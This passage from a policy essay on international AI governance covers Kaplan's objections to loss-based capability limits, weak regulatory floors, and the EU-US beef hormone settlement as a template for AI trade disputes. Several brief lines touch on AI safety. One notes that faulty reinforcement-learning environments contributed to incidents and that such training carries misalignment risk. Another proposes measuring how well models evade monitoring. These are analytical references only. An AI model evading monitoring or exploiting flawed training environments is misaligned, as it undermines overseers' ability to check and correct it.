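Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's own scores, but identified three drawbacks to basing a limit on loss.

The first is that loss ignores the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks such as solving problems and writing code and is rewarded for success. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's article, gives his figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, against o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

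Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could adjust its training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model, and so avoid the limit with almost no downside. His third is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic uses thousands of practice environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

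Ivanov measures the first problem in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. Among models that anyone can download, he found that abilities at a given perplexity still improved about half as fast as those of the best such models, plausibly 35 to 75 percent as fast. If the same were true of the leading companies' models, a limit would at most halve the speed of progress. He isn't sure it would be, especially if companies put all their effort into methods the limit didn't cover.

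The limit would also be hard to set. According to the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, OpenAI's pretraining scores barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although GPT-5.2 was far more capable. A limit just beyond GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all of that progress. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted there, objects that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which score. Regulators therefore could not tell in advance which score would be dangerous.

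Comparing companies is easier. Models divide text into pieces of different sizes, which changes their scores. Suppose one model splits a text into 250 pieces and needs 2 bits to encode each, while another splits it into 200 pieces and needs 2.5 bits each. Their perplexities per piece are 4 and about 5.7, but they predict the text equally well because both need 500 bits for the whole text. Regulators could measure bits per character on a secret text that no developer had trained on. That would make honest developers' scores comparable, but it would not catch a developer who deliberately made a score worse.

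OpenAI and Anthropic are closer than this exchange suggests. Kaplan himself says Pachocki proposed limits based on loss "and other measurements". Kaplan wants to add what finished models can do, how well they can evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. His objections are strong against using perplexity alone, but much weaker against using it as one of several triggers, any of which would stop a lab. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, similarly argues that progress in monitoring AI deserves at least as much attention as the usual measures of performance.

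Adding more measures would make cheating harder, but it would also complicate agreement because each measure needs its own limit. A limit near the frontier would also bind the leading American labs first. Companies some way behind could accept it without slowing down at first and catch up while the leaders waited, so a US administration that values its lead would have a reason to resist.

### Does a low floor make things worse?

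A weak floor can make weak practice respectable, because a company that meets it can tell customers, courts and regulators that it follows the international rules, and a government can cite the agreement as a reason to do nothing more. The White House accord of September 2026 is an obvious target for this criticism. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes voluntary commitments to internal controls, internal and outside audits, and board oversight, and reports that the administration was considering making them binding. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

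Anterola and colleagues argue that companies already face pressure to match whichever competitor has the weakest safeguards, and that a common minimum reduces that pressure. A minimum should also be compared with what would happen without the agreement, which is often no common rule. The Montreal Protocol's first limits were too weak to save the ozone layer, but the treaty created the institutions that made stricter limits possible.

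Montreal only partly supports this reply, because its members could tighten the limits by majority vote and had money to help those that struggled. Rotterdam had no comparable funds and could not add to its list by majority vote, and after almost twenty years chrysotile is still not listed. Whether a low floor gets raised depends heavily on who can raise it. An AI agreement would have a better chance if a large majority could tighten its thresholds, as under Montreal, and if it required a review whenever a new model passed the tests those thresholds were based on.

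The text could also limit the harm from a low floor by providing that meeting the floor is no defence if a model hurts someone, and that no member may cite the floor to strike down another's stricter rule. The second clause matters because a floor can become a ceiling, as it would if Washington adopted a weak federal standard and used it to override California's stricter one. With these clauses, a floor that constrained even one careless developer would be an improvement. A floor that let each developer define its own compliance might constrain none, and governments would then get credit for acting without having protected anyone.

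## Living with an unresolved dispute

The EU and the United States have never agreed on whether beef from hormone-treated cattle is safe, and WTO judges never made a final ruling on whether the EU's revised ban is lawful. American ranchers still sell beef from untreated cattle to Europe, under a deal that leaves the ban in place. Governments that cannot agree on a common rule, even a minimal one, can sometimes agree on compensation for the trade their disagreement blocks.

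### Tariffs on Roquefort

The EU had until 13 May 1999 to comply with the ruling against its ban. It had not finished its new studies by then, and it kept the ban. WTO rules let the winning country respond by raising tariffs on the loser's goods, up to the value of its own lost trade. The United States asked for $202 million a year and WTO arbitrators allowed $116.8 million, according to the Congressional Research Service report *The U.S.-EU Beef Hormone Dispute*. The arbitrators allowed Canada 11.3 million Canadian dollars.

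In July 1999 the United States imposed duties of 100 percent on a list of European products, including Roquefort cheese, truffles, mustard and chocolate. It spared British goods because Britain supported lifting the ban on hormone-treated beef. American imports of the listed products fell from about $130 million a year before the duties to under $15 million in 2008. The duties hurt European food producers and American importers, who had no say over hormone policy, and American ranchers gained nothing directly.

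After revising its ban in 2003, the EU argued that it now complied and that the sanctions should end. The Americans replied that the new studies still showed no risk from eating the meat. After the 2008 ruling, both the ban and the sanctions continued. In January 2009 the outgoing Bush administration announced a longer list of products and a 300 percent duty on Roquefort. The Obama administration postponed these changes while it negotiated.

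### Duty-free beef in exchange for peace

In May 2009 the two sides signed a memorandum of understanding, with neither conceding anything about the science. The EU opened a duty-free quota for beef from cattle that had never received growth hormones. In return, the United States dropped the planned duties and kept only a reduced version of the old ones, which were already 68 percent lower, according to EUbusiness.

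| Period | Goods facing special American duties | Duty-free quota for hormone-free beef |
|---|---|---|
| 1989–1996 | About $93 million a year | None |
| 1999–2009 | $116.8 million a year | None |
| 2009–2011 | About $38 million a year | 20,000 tonnes |
| 2011–2012 | None | 20,000 tonnes |
| 2012–2019 | None | 45,000 tonnes |
| Since 2020 | None | 45,000 tonnes, with a growing share reserved for the United States |

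Any country with suitable beef could use the quota, and this nearly ended the deal. From 2013 to 2015 the United States shipped 17,000 to 18,000 tonnes a year, about two-fifths of the total, and Australia, Uruguay and Argentina supplied much of the rest. American meat companies complained that the EU had not honoured the agreement, and in December 2016 the US government took steps to restore the sanctions. The EU replied that it had done everything it promised.

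A 2019 agreement divided the quota. The American share began at 18,500 tonnes and reached its full 35,000 tonnes in 2026, which leaves 10,000 for everyone else. American officials expected duty-free sales to grow from $150 million to $420 million a year, according to USTR's *United States and European Union Sign Breakthrough Agreement on U.S. Beef Access* (2019). Under the US Department of State's *Agreement Between the United States of America and the European Union* (2019), the United States may not use its right to retaliate while the deal lasts, and neither side may ask the WTO for a new ruling on the ban. The two governments must review the arrangement by December 2029. Either may leave with six months' notice, and both then recover their previous legal rights.

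The ban has since survived a much larger negotiation. In the 2025 trade deal, the EU agreed to remove its tariffs on American industrial goods and accepted American tariffs of up to 15 percent on most of its own exports. But the European Commission called its food safety rules a "clear red line", according to Food Safety News' *EU protects food standards in agreement with U.S*. The EU offered better access for American pork and bison, but not for beef. When EU legislators agreed in May 2026 on how to carry out the deal, they opened the market only to certain "non-sensitive" farm products, according to the European Commission's *Commission welcomes political agreement on implementation of EU-US trade deal* (2026).

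Many people disliked the settlement. Some American farm groups objected that the ban remained and that the EU had admitted nothing about the science. South American exporters lost room in the quota, although the change required the large suppliers' consent. In the Irish Farmers Journal, a farmers' representative called the 2019 deal another case of beef farmers "being sacrificed for other sectors". Consumers had also paid higher prices for beef in Europe and cheese in America.

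The settlement also did not establish whether the beef was safe. In 2007 the EU's food risk assessor said it was unknown whether hormone residues add to the cancer risk from red meat. The settlement then removed much of the pressure to find out, because the question would no longer go before a judge.

The two governments could live with the dispute because the harm was bearable whichever side was wrong. If the EU was wrong, American ranchers were needlessly losing perhaps $100 million a year in sales. If the Americans were wrong, the only estimate the judges had in 1998 implied two or three extra cancers a year across the EU.

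The settlement also depended on conditions that frontier AI may not meet. Ranchers could keep hormone-free beef separate, arbitrators could estimate the value of the lost trade, the EU had something to offer in return, and the WTO could limit the retaliation.

### Separate versions of a model

Keeping hormone-free beef separate takes a lot of work. Ranchers sign a statement that their animals have never received hormones, slaughterhouses handle those animals apart from others, and independent laboratories test tissue samples. Under the 2019 agreement, EU officials can ask to carry out checks in the United States alongside American officials.

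A company that runs an AI model on its own servers can separate its customers by country more cheaply. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. About four weeks later it restored access, adding an age check and a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training. Companies can also delay a product's release in a market with strict rules. Google opened its chatbot Bard to Americans in March 2023 and to EU users in July, after discussions with Ireland's privacy regulator.

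Some users will get around such barriers, for example with software that makes them appear to be in another country. But a consumer rule is still useful if 2 percent of Europeans reach the unrestricted version of a chatbot, because it protects the other 98 percent. Certifiers could check the European version by sampling its answers, as laboratories sample meat.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are much harder to separate by region. When Meta released Llama 3.2 in 2024, its licence barred people and companies based in the EU from using the versions that process images. But anyone elsewhere could copy the files, and the restriction did not apply to people using products that contained the model. A regional version with stronger safeguards would not help much either, because users can remove the safeguards by retraining the model.

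A strict country can still regulate what its own companies do with an open model. If a Spanish bank uses one to screen job applicants, Spanish regulators can inspect the bank no matter where the model came from. With open weights, a ban on possession is therefore harder to enforce than a rule about use, and most of the EU's rules on discrimination are about use.

### Putting a price on a missing model

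The harm from a trade barrier is hard to value, even for a familiar product. In a recent dispute over American duties on Spanish olives, the United States calculated that the EU was losing at most $6.15 million a year, while the arbitrator put the loss at $13.64 million, according to Kanth (2025), in *WTO*. Both used sales figures and estimates of how buyers and sellers respond to prices, yet the arbitrator's figure was more than double.

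For AI, the loss depends on how customers respond. Suppose an American developer has 2 million European subscribers who each pay $20 a month, or $480 million a year, and EU rules keep its newest model off the market. If every subscriber stays with the older model, the developer loses nothing. If 5 percent leave for a French rival, it loses $24 million a year. If those customers leave for another American company instead, the United States as a whole loses nothing, which matters because trade sanctions compensate countries rather than firms.

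The largest loss might fall on European businesses that would have used the new model, and that loss is also left out when sanctions are calculated. An annual figure would also go out of date quickly. The award for beef stayed the same for ten years, but a fixed amount would make no sense for a product that a company replaces every few months.

The trade lost to a narrower rule is easier to estimate. The EU's AI Act bans most software that infers employees' emotions at work. If an American company charges an extra $10 a month per worker for a mood-scoring feature in its call-centre software, and European employers would have bought it for 50,000 workers, the ban costs the company $6 million a year in sales. A dispute over one feature could fit the beef hormones model quite well.

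### An appeal that nobody can hear

WTO arbitrators limited the American sanctions to $116.8 million, so the EU knew what its ban would cost and could decide to pay. No one can count on such a limit now, because the WTO has not guaranteed a binding decision with a right of appeal since 11 December 2019, as the EU complains in *EU Statements Made at the Regular Dispute Settlement Body Meeting* (EEAS, 2026). The Appellate Body has no judges because the United States blocks new appointments. Kanth (2026) reports in *Trade* that it did so for the 98th time in June 2026, against a proposal from 130 members. The American government says members have not addressed its fundamental concerns about how the system works.

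A government that loses before a panel can therefore appeal to an empty court, and the case stops there. The United States did this in February 2026 after losing a dispute over its clean energy tax credits. Older cases with final rulings can still lead to sanctions, as the olives dispute did. The EU, China, Canada and others have set up an interim system for appeals among themselves. An AI dispute between the EU and China could go through it, but the United States has not joined.

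A court may matter less once a settlement exists. The 2019 beef agreement between the United States and the European Union took effect three days after the WTO's Appellate Body stopped working, and it has held since because both sides gain from it. In 1989, before the WTO existed, the United States imposed its first hormone tariffs without an arbitrator's permission but set them at roughly the value of the beef exports it was losing. So a government can limit its own retaliation without an arbitrator, but nothing forces it to.

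### Steel for digital rules

American pressure on EU technology rules shows what happens without that limit. In November 2025 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, offered to cut the 50 percent tariff on European steel and aluminium if the EU softened its digital rules. His main target was the Digital Markets Act, which restricts how the largest online platforms treat competitors and users. Teresa Ribera, a vice-president of the European Commission, replied that the rules were "not up for negotiation", according to Bloomberg's *EU Rejects US Demand to Ease Tech Rules for Lower Steel Tariffs* (2025).

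The dispute has since widened. In December 2025 the US Trade Representative named European companies that could face fees or restrictions, including the French AI developer Mistral, according to Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax*. In July 2026 the EU fined Google 890 million euros under the Digital Markets Act, and the next day President Trump announced an investigation that could lead to new tariffs (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). In October the Americans repeated the steel offer as a warning, according to a POLITICO report quoted by Penfrat (2026). The 15 percent tariff on EU goods that Washington proposed in November is based instead on a complaint about excess manufacturing capacity.

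Few of these threats mention the AI Act, and the clearest link between them is timing. In the week before Lutnick's visit, the Commission proposed softening its data protection law and the AI Act, a package that Eunews (2025) described as already winking at American multinationals. But European companies had also asked for a delay, and the technical standards they needed to comply with the Act were late. American pressure may have contributed, but the evidence does not show that it was decisive.

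In the 2009 beef deal, the EU kept its rule and compensated the American beef industry with market access for beef the EU had no objection to. Lutnick's steel offer would instead require the EU to weaken the disputed rule, and the benefit would go to European steelmakers, with nothing for the people the rule protects.

A deal closer to the 2009 one would leave the AI Act alone and give American developers something else they want. The EU could accept American laboratories' test reports, for example, or promise quicker decisions on new models. It could also open more public contracts to American companies, though European governments that want to depend less on American technology would resist. But the American government has mostly asked for changes to the rules.

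### Harms a settlement can and cannot manage

A settlement can manage many disputes over consumer protection and rights. It need not trade away rights for money, which some people would object to. In the beef deal, the EU compensated exporters for lost sales and kept its ban on hormone-treated beef. Similarly, the EU could keep its ban on mood-scoring software and offer the United States some compensation, leaving European workers as well protected as before. The EU would not need to persuade Americans that the software is wrong, and American employers could go on using it.

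Adapting AI systems to each country's rules works only when the harm stays where those rules apply. A sexual deepfake of a Spanish woman harms her whether it was made in Spain or the United States, but restrictions on the Spanish version of an image generator protect her only from people using that version. For such harms, governments need some shared minimum standard, or at least help from foreign police and platforms.

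Catastrophic harms that cross borders fail this test most clearly, because the strict country could have perfect certificates and a generous quota and still be no safer.

The strict country could demand compensation for the danger, as economists suggest charging polluters, only if the two sides agreed on the size of the risk, which is what they are arguing about. Suppose a disaster would cost Europe $5 trillion. If the EU puts the chance at 1 in 1,000 a year, the risk is worth $5 billion a year. If the United States puts it at 1 in 100,000, the risk is worth $50 million a year. Arbitrators could study sales figures in a dispute over olives, but such figures would not help them choose between these two estimates. The payments would also leave Europe in as much danger as before unless they persuaded developers to be more careful.

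Delay is also much more dangerous with AI. The beef dispute did limited damage in each of the twenty years between the first American tariffs in 1989 and the memorandum of 2009. If the annual chance of an AI disaster were 1 in 1,000, the total risk over twenty years of disagreement would be about 2 percent. The right to raise tariffs would do little to compensate for such a disaster.
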